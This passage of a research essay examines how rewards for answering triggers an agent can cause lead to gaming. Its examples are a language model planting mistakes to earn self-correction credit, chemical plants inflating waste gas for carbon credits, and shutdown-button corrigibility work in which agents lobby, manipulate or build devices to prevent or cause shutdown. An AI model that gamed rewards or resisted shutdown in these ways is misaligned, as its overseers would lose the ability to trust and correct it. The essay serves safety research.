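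The loop might also operate between habits within one model. Suppose the model writes the conversations for its next round of training, and the developer keeps only the replies that the judge rates well. Some replies come from a careful habit, and others from a seeding habit of making small mistakes and correcting every mistake in the conversation. The judge prefers the careful replies at first. But the seeding habit puts more mistakes into the next round's conversations, where correcting every mistake improves the judge's ratings more.

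This feedback can start only if mistakes are already common enough. Let b be the judge's bonus for a correction, d the penalty for a new mistake, y the share of conversations that contain a mistake, and a the chance that a careful reply corrects one. The seeding habit scores higher only if yb(1 − a) > d. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.1, mistakes must appear in more than half of all conversations if careful replies correct 60% of them. If careful replies correct 90%, the seeding habit can't score higher, however common mistakes are. A helpful model would correct most of the mistakes it saw, so it would get most of the bonus without planting any.

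No proof or experiment on language models supports the hypothesis yet. Kumar and colleagues report one result that bears on it indirectly. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash for three rounds to imitate its own conversations, keeping only those in which a right second answer replaced a wrong first one. This filter selects for mistakes, yet first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 55.4%. But three rounds may be too few for the feedback to build up, and the result is little evidence against the hypothesis if the model imitated only the corrections and not the mistakes before them.

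### What happens to first answers

No published study appears to have measured how often language models released in 2025 or 2026 make a mistake on purpose so they can correct it. The best available substitute is the accuracy of first answers, which should fall if deliberate mistakes become common.

| Training method | Model | Test | First answers right, before | First answers right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
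| SCoRe | Gemini 1.5 Flash | MATH | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| SCoRe | Gemini 1.0 Pro | HumanEval (programming) | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| SCoRe, rerun by Abbasloo and Cheng | Qwen3-8B | Average of nine benchmarks | 53.3% | 55.3% |
| SCoRe, rerun by Abbasloo and Cheng | Gemma-2 9B | Average of nine benchmarks | 27.0% | 32.9% |
| Self-Disagreement | Qwen3-8B | Average of nine benchmarks | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Self-Disagreement | Gemma-2 9B | Average of nine benchmarks | 27.0% | 36.9% |
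| Reflect, Retry, Reward | Qwen2-7B | Function calls | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Reflect, Retry, Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 31.7% | 41.6% |

The only fall is on HumanEval, by two of the benchmark's 164 problems. In the rerun of SCoRe on Gemma-2 9B, first answers improved, but their accuracy ended about four points below the roughly 37% reached with each of the other methods that Abbasloo and Cheng compared. Planted mistakes would produce a shortfall like this, but there are more ordinary explanations. SCoRe kept first attempts close to the original model's for half of the training, about 5% of first attempts during training had an unreadable format, and accuracy varied widely among the three runs.

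It is also unclear whether the second attempt's reward counted toward the first attempt in that rerun. Abbasloo and Cheng gave each turn its own reward, "with no discounting across turns". If this means that the second attempt's reward counted in full toward the first, γα was 10, and it is surprising that first answers improved at all. If only its own reward counted toward each turn, the rerun matched the original design and gave the model no incentive to err first.

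First-answer accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned to plant mistakes. If training improves a model's mathematics by ten points but also teaches it to plant mistakes on 2% of questions, accuracy still rises by eight points. Accuracy can also fall when nothing rewards mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues applied SCoRe to a small Gemma model, its first-answer accuracy on a variant of MATH fell from 21.4% to 17.5% after the first part of Stage I. The reward in that stage applied only to the second attempt. By the end of Stage II, first-answer accuracy had risen to 23.4%.

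A better test would ask a model the same questions with and without telling it that it will have a chance to correct its answer. If the model makes mistakes to get credit for fixing them, it should make more when it expects another turn and fix nearly all of the extra ones. Researchers could also test the formula directly by training a small open model with SCoRe at γ = 1 and varying α. On questions the model can reliably answer, first attempts should stay accurate at α = 0.5 and get worse at α = 2.

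## What happened when factories were paid to destroy their own waste gas?

Like a robot that earns a point for every mess it cleans, some chemical companies have had the chance to earn more by making more waste to destroy, and their monitoring reports record how they responded. The companies make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon, in a process that also produces the waste gas HFC-23. By the estimate used at the time, HFC-23 warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A plant can adjust its process to produce less HFC-23, but it has to burn or release the rest. Plants in developing countries generally released it.

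The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, gave them a reason to stop. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere. Each credit let a buyer in a richer country emit one more tonne. Nineteen HCFC-22 plants joined, eleven of them in China. The trigger here is the production of waste gas, and the response is its destruction. The operator controls the trigger and earns credits for each response.

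Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, worth about €140,000 at the early price of €12 each. Running the incinerator cost around $900 a tonne, according to *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request for tighter rules from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. Making an extra tonne of waste also used up ingredients that could have become the refrigerant HCFC-22, but that sold in China for only about €800 to €1,500 a tonne in 2008. The payment was therefore many times what was needed to make producing extra waste profitable. Another campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), cites an estimate that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost €100 million. One Indian producer reported $187 million from credits in the 2012 financial year and $15.5 million from selling refrigerant.

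### Plants that produced up to the cap

The regulators expected some of this and set two caps for each plant, above which waste earned nothing. Both caps were based on the plant's record from 2000 to 2004. The production cap was the plant's highest annual output of HCFC-22. The waste cap was its lowest annual waste rate (tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22), or 3% if that was lower.

Most plants operated at or near the caps on waste rates and production. In eleven of the 17 projects Carbon Market Watch examined, the waste rate stayed at the cap or just above it, although most plants' rates had varied much more before the scheme. *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, by the UN's CDM Meth Panel, which advised on the crediting rules, counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the production cap, six that exceeded it and two that stayed below it.

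The most informative cases are two plants that reached their production caps so early that they could earn no credits for an entire reporting period. Both ran at significantly lower waste rates during that period. The Changshu plant in China, whose waste cap was 1.64%, averaged 1.1% over five months. Waste rates depend partly on how hard a plant is running, but Changshu was making its usual amount of HCFC-22. When credits were available, the difference between 1.1% and 1.64% was worth about 63 credits, or €760, per tonne of HCFC-22. These are only two reporting periods out of more than 160, but they show directly how the same plants ran without payment.

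A third plant, number 767 in the UN register, made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its production cap. It then cut production and, in April 2008, shut down. It started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The operator seems to have been making at least some of the refrigerant to get the waste gas.

### Russian plants without the caps

Russia's plants belonged to Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes an analysis by Schneider and Kollmuss that took advantage of a change in the rules. They compared monitoring data with historical levels at two sites. Each site had one plant making HCFC-22 and another making SF6, an insulating gas for electrical equipment. Some SF6 escapes during production, and it warms the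 climate even more than HFC-23.

Three of the four plants began under the same caps as plants in developing countries. In June 2011 their projects switched to a new method of calculating credits, which had no caps and was backdated to January 2010. Starting in the second quarter of 2011, their generation of both waste gases rose abruptly to unprecedented levels. The fourth plant joined later without caps, and its waste also rose well above historical levels. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates, and little came from higher production. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the four plants received 28–33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of the credits for periods without caps.

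The study had no comparison group of plants that kept their caps. Still, waste rose at all four plants just when extra waste began to earn extra credits, and few other causes would explain the rise in two different gases at two sites.

Some of the extra waste may have been reported but never produced. Operators of the SF6 projects claimed to prevent 93–199 tonnes of emissions a year, but Russia's national inventory had never put SF6 emissions above 53 tonnes in the years 2000 to 2007. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that SF6 waste at one plant was 16.9% of useful output between 2008 and 2010, compared with 2% before the plant could earn credits. Yet that plant's project dates from 2011 and 2012, and its operator claimed credits back to 2008. The operator couldn't have increased past waste retroactively, so unless it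 had expected the credits years in advance, the figures for the early years probably overstate what the plant produced.

### What each limit did to the incentive

The Russian episode suggests that the caps had been limiting waste, even though plants elsewhere produced right up to them. A cap removes the reward only for waste above it, so a plant that would otherwise produce less than its cap still gains by raising its waste to that level. A plant already above its cap without the reward has no reason to add more. Changshu stood to gain from producing more waste because its cap was 1.64% and its rate without payment was 1.1%.

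Basing the caps on past output also gave operators an opportunity to raise them. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, point out that operators could learn of the scheme in 2003, while the period that set their caps ran to the end of 2004. Operators therefore had a year or more to inflate their records. The production cap was easier to inflate because a single busy year could raise it, whereas the other cap was set at the plant's lowest waste rate, so a single wasteful year could not raise it.

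In November 2011 the regulators cut the highest possible waste cap from 3% to 1%, having also considered 1.4%, as CDM Watch (2011) reported. Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2%, far below any rate that plants had achieved, so that no operator could gain by raising its waste rate. A lower waste cap also makes it less profitable to produce extra refrigerant for the credits:

| Waste cap | Most credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Value at €12 a credit |
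|---|---|---|
| 3% | 351 | €4,212 |
| 1.4% | 164 | €1,966 |
| 1% | 117 | €1,404 |
| 0.2% | 23 | €281 |

Even at a credited waste rate of 1%, the credits could be worth as much as the refrigerant. At 0.2%, a plant with a real waste rate of 2% would have to burn ten tonnes of gas for each tonne that earned credits. Carbon Market Watch estimated that destroying the gas cost 8 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, so each credit would have cost the plant 80 cents. The plant would still have profited from destroying its waste if credits sold for more than that.

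The regulators also limited credits to plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. This stopped anyone from building a factory to collect credits, though some critics wrongly believed this was happening. But as the CDM Meth Panel warned, the rule gave owners a reason to keep old plants open instead of newer ones that would probably have produced less waste per tonne. It also left newer plants with no payment for destroying their waste gas.

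China taxed the revenue from these credits at 65%, which left an operator about €4 from a €12 credit. Every eligible plant joined anyway, so the after-tax payment was still well above what operators needed to take part.

In January 2011 the European Union, the largest buyer, voted to ban the credits from its carbon market starting in 2013. Other markets followed and the price collapsed. The collapse removed the incentive to make extra waste gas, but also the incentive to burn it. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, many of the companies threatened to release the gas, although they had already made large profits from the scheme.

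### Did the scheme reduce emissions?

Emissions fell while the plants were earning credits. In *HFC-23 (CHF3) emission trend response to HCFC-22 (CHClF2) production*, Miller, Rigby and colleagues (2010) used air samples from remote stations to estimate that global emissions fell from 15,000 tonnes in 2006 to 8,600 tonnes in 2009, the lowest figure in 15 years. Developing countries were rapidly increasing their production of HCFC-22 as a raw material, so Miller and colleagues attribute the fall largely to incineration under the scheme. The growth in production also explains why NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, put average emissions for 2006–2008 at 55% above those of 1990–2000.

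Such measurements cannot detect a plant making extra waste gas in order to be paid for burning it, because the burned gas never reaches the air. The extra gas harms the climate through the credits, since each credit earned by burning it lets the buyer emit another tonne of carbon dioxide with no real reduction to offset it.

Munnings and colleagues argue that the rules also erred by giving plants too little credit. The caps stayed fixed while production would probably have grown, so plants destroyed some gas without receiving credit for it. To compare the two errors, Munnings and colleagues modeled 12 projects in China and Mexico under three assumptions about how much gas the plants would have released without the scheme.

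| Assumed emissions without the scheme | Credited without a real reduction (tonnes of HFC-23) | Reduced without credit (tonnes of HFC-23) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | 7,977 over-credited |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | 15 under-credited |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | 34,000 under-credited |

They think the errors probably roughly canceled, as in the middle row. The near-perfect balance in that row is not very reliable, because it depends on a growth rate that one expert suggested, and the other assumptions give very different answers. Even if the total did balance, operators still responded to the incentive, and the regulators' caution happened to make up for it.

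### Replacing the payment with a duty

Governments have since made destroying the gas a legal duty. Under the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries must destroy HFC-23 from these plants "to the extent practicable" from 2020. According to IGSD (2024), China's rules require companies to install storage for the gas or take other measures against sudden releases, and to pause production when their destruction and storage equipment is not working.

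A duty of this kind removes the reward for making waste. Because waste now only costs the operator money, the operator gains a little by producing less of it, which is a welcome form of trigger avoidance. But the operator can also save money by releasing the gas if nobody is checking. Under the credit scheme, operators had to document how much gas they destroyed to be paid for it, though being paid by the amount also gave them a reason to exaggerate.

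Emissions reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019, after the payments had stopped and before the international duty applied. They were still about 14,000 tonnes in 2023, five times what countries had been reporting, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Chinese plants can run their incinerators for 30 to 60 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, but the amendment carries no penalties, and countries have never agreed on what "practicable" means. The United States instead set a limit of 0.1% of a plant's intended output, and its environmental regulator reports that no plant had exceeded it as of 2023.

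These figures do not prove that the duty failed. Global emissions fell by 19% between 2019 and 2023, and the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel notes that countries reported preventing 23,000 tonnes of emissions in 2023. The source of the remaining gas is also unclear. UNEP, the UN's environment program, reports that regional estimates account for only about 43% of global emissions in 2023. Some of the remaining gas may therefore come from sources that the duty does not cover.

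### How far factory owners resemble trained agents

The factories and the cleaning robot are both rewarded for each response to a trigger they control. Such a reward can favor causing the trigger, whether the decision maker reasons about it or finds the best policy by trial and error. One plant's record even looks like learning, since its waste rate was below the cap in its first reporting period and above it in every later one.

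Other plants earned less than they could have. Two made less HCFC-22 than was eligible for credits, and three let their waste rates drift above and below the cap. Carbon Market Watch suggests that these operators either had not noticed the incentive or did not want to exploit it. An agent trained only to maximize its reward might also fail to notice the incentive, but it would have no scruples about exploiting it.

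Unlike most trained agents, the plants' owners could read the rules, plan around them before they took effect and press to keep or change them. They also had powerful allies. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, publicly defended the crediting rules, as the Environmental Investigation Agency (2010) complained. China's government had collected almost $2 billion from its tax on credits by the end of 2012, mostly from HFC-23 projects. In Russia, the projects themselves adopted the revised plans that removed the caps, and an auditing firm approved the plans. A robot in training usually cannot renegotiate its reward, so it is more like the Chinese and Mexican plants, which worked under fixed caps, than the Russian ones.

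## Can payments be set so that causing the trigger gains nothing?

The chemical plants earned credits for destroying waste gas but paid nothing for producing it. If the scheme had charged as much for each tonne produced as it paid for each tonne destroyed, producing extra waste would have earned the plants nothing, though few owners would have volunteered to join. A robot's designer can impose an equivalent penalty without needing the robot's agreement.

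The robot that earns one point for each mess it cleans nets 0.75 on average by pushing over a cup and mopping up. If it also loses one point for every new mess, whoever makes it, the same cycle nets −0.25, so the robot has no reason to start. It still cleans up after other people, because it has already lost the point for their mess and trying to clean it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 more than doing nothing.

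### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave this idea a general form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, which gives an agent extra reward for progress so that it learns faster. In slides on the paper with the same title, Klassen (2016) recounts how shaping went wrong for an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent earned reward for moving toward the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles.

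The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay only for changes in it. A step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, meaning that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. For the cleaning robot, let the potential be −w times the number of messes on the floor. A new mess then costs γw, and cleaning it earns w. If the robot cleans at the next step, that w counts only γ times as much, so the two cancel. They also cancel if the mess stays longer, because each step with a mess on the floor earns (1 − γ)w. The next table follows one mess with w = 1 and γ = 0.9.

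| Step | What happens | Extra reward | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot makes a mess | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | The mess stays on the floor | +0.1 | +0.09 |
| 3 | The mess stays on the floor | +0.1 | +0.081 |
| 4 | The robot cleans it up | +1 | +0.729 |
| Total | | +0.3 | 0 |

The totals differ because only the discounted rewards cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps of a cycle can earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping. This corrects the common statement that a cycle generates no shaping reward. The γ in the formula therefore has to match the one used in training. A robot that gave later rewards full weight would gain 0.1 for every step that a mess lay on the floor, so it would have a reason to make messes and leave them there.

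Over a whole run, every potential except the first and the last cancels, so the extra reward adds the same constant to the score of every policy. Shaping of this form therefore never changes which policies are best, as Ng and colleagues proved. They also proved that this is the only form of step-by-step extra reward, apart from rescaling the reward, that is sure to leave the best policies unchanged when the designer knows nothing about the environment or the main reward.

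The guarantee means that adding shaping to Rule B leaves the robot pushing over a cup every morning, since that was already the best policy. Shaping alone cannot make a robot clean either, because cleaning takes effort and shaping adds no net reward to offset it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero when an episode ends for the guarantee to hold. With γ = 1, a robot that lost a point for a spill therefore gets the point back at the end of the day, even if the coffee is still on the carpet.

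### Paying for the state of the room

Something else in the reward must favor a clean room. One option is to leave out the refund at closing time. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that the best policy can change when episodes end with a nonzero potential, and its method allows this for a while to speed up learning. In the office this change is useful, because the robot now loses a point for every mess left at the end of the day. If there is at most one spill a day, each day's reward is one point lower than under Rule A, so the robot behaves exactly as it does under that rule.

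The designer could also leave γ out of the formula, so that the agent loses w when a new mess appears and gains w when it cleans it. An agent that discounts then loses a little on every mess. With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, a mess that the robot cleans three steps later gives it a total of −1 + 0.729 = −0.271. A penalty of 0.1 for each step the mess remains has the same effect, since 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271. The designer could impose this penalty directly instead, which amounts to Russell and Norvig's rule of awarding a point for every clean square.

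The robot gains nothing by causing a spill under either reward. A spill dirties a clean room, and the robot can at best spend effort to clean it again, so V₁ never exceeds V₀.

The drawback of charging the robot for uncleaned spills is that it then wants to avoid spills. Suppose it loses w for each spill left on the floor at closing time. It will clean only if sw exceeds c, which requires w to be above 0.11. Each spill then lowers its payoff by c + (1 − s)w on average, counting effort and failed attempts, which is also more than 0.11. But the robot guards the cups whenever a spill would lower its payoff by more than 0.1, so any charge large enough to make it clean spills also makes it guard the cups.

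If the agent loses by the trigger occurring, it has a reason to prevent the trigger. The designer wants this when the trigger is a hazard, but not when it is a request for help, because the agent may then discourage requests, for example by making the help desk hard to find.

### Compensating the agent for the trigger

When the trigger is neutral, the designer wants a value gap close to zero. One way to get this is to add the earlier bonus b to Rule A for any spill, cleaned or not, which makes Δ = −0.2 + b. The agent starts manufacturing spills when b is above 0.2625, as before, but it stops guarding against them when b is above 0.1.

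| Payment for any spill | Guard | Leave | Make | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 | Guard |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Leave |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.05 | Make |

Once there is a spill, the robot keeps the payment whatever it does next, so trying to clean it up is still worth 0.8 more than doing nothing.

The range is narrower if the robot can choose what to spill. It is certain to clean up water spilled on the tiles beside the mop cupboard, so making that spill earns 0.85 + b. With b = 0.2, the robot gets 1.05 for the spill, compared with 1.00 for leaving the cups alone. The payment must stay below 0.1375 to prevent this as well. The designer could instead pay 0.2 for a carpet spill and only 0.1 for a tile spill, so that each payment just covers what the robot expects to lose. With a better mop, the payments would no longer match the expected losses, the same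 problem that arose with the bonus for cleaned spills.

For an actual spill, the designer should not want this balance, because the office is better off when the robot guards the cups. Compensation makes more sense for requests, because preventing one usually means hiding.

### The shutdown button

The fullest study of this balance concerns an AI system with an off button, where the trigger is someone pressing the button and the response is shutting down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask for a reward under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button but has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. The agent should build other machines only if they obey the button too, and when nobody has pressed it, the agent should otherwise do its normal task.

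In a model by Soares and colleagues, an agent acts, its programmers choose whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent earns its normal reward if the button isn't pressed and a fixed reward for shutting down if it is. Soares and colleagues prove that if the fixed reward is low enough, the agent will give up some reward to make the programmers less likely to press the button. If the fixed reward is high enough, the agent will give up some reward to make them more likely to press it. They add that an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

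In the simplest case, the incentive disappears when the fixed reward equals the most the agent could earn if nobody pressed the button. If manipulating people or the button reduces what the agent earns, a nearby value also works, but the range of such values narrows as that loss shrinks. In the office example, the range from 0.1 to 0.2625 narrows to the single value 0.2 as the losses from guarding and making fall to zero.

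Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated both failures. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car. People slowly discover the drawbacks of petrol cars and, if the agent does not interfere, press a button after six steps to stop petrol car production. From then on the agent loses 2 for each petrol car it makes, so it switches to electric cars. Before the press, it can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. When electric cars earned 1.5 each after the press, the agent lobbied for a later press. At 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one, and at 2 it did not lobby.

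Holtman points out that somebody has to build this balance into the reward before the agent starts. If people chose the value only when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them over the value instead, much as the owners of the chemical plants could lobby for looser caps.

A single payment also won't work for an agent that faces varied situations. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves the theorem described earlier, that an agent with a preference about the button press will act on it. The proof doesn't assume that the agent maximizes an expected reward. Apart from the assumption that the agent is indifferent to tampering, its assumptions are weaker, for example that the agent has transitive preferences, thinks one step ahead and likes a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.

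A second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. It might discover zero to five facts before an early shutdown and zero to five in a longer run, which makes 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of options consistently, it can be indifferent in at most six of these 36 pairs. A fixed payment for being shut down would make the agent indifferent in a few pairs, but in the rest it would still prefer either the short run or the long one.

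Thornley also doubts that having to sacrifice something to tamper will deter a patient agent. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will, under similar assumptions, give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown tomorrow.

### A payment that adjusts itself

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had already proposed a payment that varies with the situation. His example is an AI system that its guards can destroy with explosives, and he wants the system to be indifferent to whether the explosives go off. His method takes the reward that follows the event, subtracts the average reward the agent would expect given the event, and adds the average reward it would expect if the event did not occur. For the robot, this is a payment of V₀ − V₁, recalculated for each situation. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this correction will not give up any reward, however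 small, to change the chance of a press.

Armstrong recommended applying the method to an event whose probability the agent cannot alter, such as a quantum measurement. But an agent can make a spill or a button press happen in some circumstances and not in others. Soares and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a coin toss that gives the agent a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the average reward without a press is 10. The compensation raises the reward after a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

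The same thing could happen in the office. Suppose the robot also delivers mail, which goes well on half of all days and then earns an extra point. If the robot pushes over a cup whenever the mail has gone badly, the only days without a spill are good ones. The average reward for those days rises by 0.5, and the compensation raises the reward on bad days to match. The robot therefore gains by causing spills, which the compensation was supposed to prevent. If it caused a spill every day, there would be no days without one to average, and Armstrong warns that the correction can then require dividing zero by zero.

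Recalculating the payment to keep it balanced also removes the agent's reason to prepare for the trigger. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, because the correction compensates it for whatever it loses if they don't stop. A robot with the same correction would neglect its mop. If maintenance raises the robot's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9, that maintenance is worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 a day under a fixed payment. Under a recalculated payment it is worth nothing, because a worse mop brings more compensation. A fixed payment preserves the incentive to prepare, but it can become unbalanced over time.

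*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) found further difficulties in small decision problems. The agents try to learn what people value, but one in ten has an error in its reward, which the shutdown button is meant to catch. With a large reward for shutting down, the agent shut itself down even when its reward was correct, so it did no useful work. Carey then set the shutdown reward equal to what the agent would earn by continuing once it had reached the button. The agent let people switch it off if bypassing the button slightly lowered its total reward, but if bypassing slightly raised the total, it avoided the button and went on to do harm.

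The robot's lower threshold, −g/q, explains this sensitivity. Suppose that moving the cups also makes the desks easier to dust, so that guarding earns the robot 0.01 instead of costing 0.02. The threshold rises from −0.1 to 0.05, and a robot with a value gap of zero now guards. Only a payment between 0.25 and 0.2625 would stop it from guarding and from making. Making the agent exactly indifferent doesn't solve the problem either, because then nothing determines what it does. Carey considers letting a human break the ties but rejects the idea, since the agent would have to defer whenever its actions affected the chance of a shutdown.

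### What indifference can guarantee

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a variant called causal indifference, due to Taylor, that gives the agent a reason to prepare. The agent plans for both a world in which the shutdown instruction arrives and one in which it does not, and ignores any effect its actions have on which one occurs. A robot might weigh a day with a spill at 0.2 and a day without one at 0.8, whatever it does to the cups. Guarding against spills and making them then only reduce the robot's reward, while maintaining the mop is again worth 0.08 a day. The designer must be able to estimate what would happen if a spill simply occurred, which requires a model of cause and effect, not just a record of past days.

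Carey and Everitt then ask whether such agents leave people in control. They want the agent to shut down whenever asked, to make sure the person asks whenever continuing would be harmful, and to remain safe to shut down at any time. They prove that ordinary utility indifference can give a weak version of this, in which the agent obeys the instructions that actually arise. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent will still be able to obey them when they arise. Causal indifference gives the full version and requires only that some obedient policy exist.

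The weak point in both proofs is their further assumption that an indifferent agent will leave the person well enough informed to give the right instruction. Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that earns reward for keeping a user talking. If the bot is indifferent to being switched off, it has no reason either to mislead the user about when to stop or to tell them what they need to know.

Holtman is more optimistic. He builds a safety layer based on Armstrong's idea and proves that it meets all five of Soares and colleagues' demands in a large class of settings without hostile forces. Carey and Everitt nonetheless write that no algorithm so far meets all of Soares and colleagues' criteria, and they count Holtman's among the indifference methods. These claims may be compatible, because Holtman works from the formal demands on the reward, while Carey and Everitt use a broader description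 that includes not deceiving people and repairing a broken button. Holtman added in 2020 that his later work contains an agent that meets every formal demand but is still less correctable than one would like.

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, thinks the balance is nearly impossible to achieve and would give the agent absolute duties instead. Such an agent may prefer that nobody press the button, but it has a duty not to interfere and a duty to comply. The designer then doesn't need to calculate a payment. However, as Barrington acknowledges, the agent would still gain by finding a loophole, so the approach depends on how precisely the designer states the duties.

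Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that this can sacrifice any amount of performance. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps. The measure of neutrality is also a problem for triggers, because it is highest when every outcome is equally likely. In an office where accidents happen on 20% of days, a robot would have to push over a cup on 37.5% of days to make days with and without a spill equally common.

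### When causing a shutdown is the right thing to do

Much of this work treats causing a button press as a fault, just as it treats preventing one. In June 2026 Thorstad dropped the requirement that an agent not cause a press from his statement of the problem, because it may be good for an agent to encourage people to shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. That seems right, and it also applies when less is at stake. A robot that finds its battery overheating should ask someone to switch it off, but a reward that made it perfectly indifferent to being switched off would give it no reason to ask.

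*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a middle position. It treats the instruction to shut down as part of a game in which the agent assists a person, and it requires that the agent always have a better option than blocking a shutdown that is right or causing one that is wrong. This fits the earlier distinction between harmful, neutral and wanted triggers, since a shutdown can be any of these. But the agent must be able to tell which kind it is facing, and a designer who could rely on that would have much less need for a shutdown button.

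*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes furthest, defending agents that aim to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm, so the shutdown would act as a tripwire. The main objection, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that the agent might manipulate people into pressing the button. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it looks, which is plausible if the agent can press the button itself. If it can't, it would still gain by frightening the people who can.

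### Scoring the share of triggers answered

A designer could try to avoid these calculations by scoring the share of triggers that the agent answers. An agent that answers one request out of one scores 1, and so does an agent that answers ten out of ten, so the number of requests seems not to matter.

On a day without triggers, the fraction is zero out of zero, which is undefined. If there is at most one spill a day, counting such a day as 1 gives Rule A, and counting it as 0 gives Rule B.

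The incentive is different on days with several triggers. Suppose there can be a spill on the tiles, which the robot can always clean, and another on a pale carpet, which it manages to clean half the time.

| Spills that day | Average share cleaned |
|---|---|
| Tiles only | 1 |
| Carpet only | 0.5 |
| Tiles and carpet | 0.75 |

If somebody has already spilled coffee on the carpet, the robot can raise its expected score from 0.5 to 0.75 by causing the easy trigger, a water spill on the tiles. The effort of pushing the cup and mopping up subtracts 0.15, leaving a net gain of 0.10. If the accident was on the tiles, the robot benefits from preventing the hard trigger, a carpet spill, which would lower its score by 0.25 and require effort worth another 0.1. If a carpet spill has a 20% chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.07. The robot can prevent that loss by guarding the cups, which subtracts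 0.02.

The general rule is simple. If an agent expects to answer a share r of n triggers, one more trigger that it will answer with probability s changes the expected share by

(s − r)/(n + 1).

Causing a trigger raises the agent's average if the trigger is easier than its average so far, and lowers it if the trigger is harder. An agent with a poor record therefore gains from causing fairly ordinary triggers. One that has answered every trigger so far gains nothing by causing more, and has a reason to avoid any it might fail to answer. Improving the agent shifts its incentive from causing triggers toward avoiding them.

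The gain from each extra trigger shrinks as triggers accumulate. With ten carpet spills, adding one on the tiles raises the score by only about 0.045, which is less than the robot loses by making the spill. Software that can create triggers with almost no effort has no such limit. A help desk that has answered 80 of 100 questions can raise its score from 80% to 90% by generating and answering 100 trivial ones, perhaps by splitting simple questions into several tickets.

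Scoring easy and hard triggers separately would stop the robot from using tile spills to make up for failures on the carpet. But someone would have to sort the triggers by difficulty, and the robot could still look for the easiest cases in each group. Dividing the number of answers by a fixed number of expected triggers does not help, because the score then rewards each mess cleaned, and the robot again gains by making messes to clean. Deducting a fixed amount for each unanswered trigger removes any gain from adding easy ones, but the robot then goes back to guarding the cups and the help desk to hiding.

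## Can credit be limited to triggers the agent did not cause?

A designer who wants the robot to clean up other people's spills could give no reward for cleaning up spills that the robot caused. To do this, the designer compares each day with what would have happened under a baseline policy, such as leaving the cups alone. Rule C gives the robot a reward of 1 if there is a spill, the robot cleans it up, and a spill would also have occurred under the baseline policy. The comparison keeps everything outside the robot's control the same, so if a colleague was going to knock over a cup at three o'clock, she does so in the baseline too. The caps on waste gas were a crude version of this rule, with a plant's past output as the baseline.

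A spill that the robot makes now earns credit only on the 20% of days when a spill would have happened anyway. The robot can't tell which days those are, so it has to clean every time, and making a spill earns 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.03 on average.

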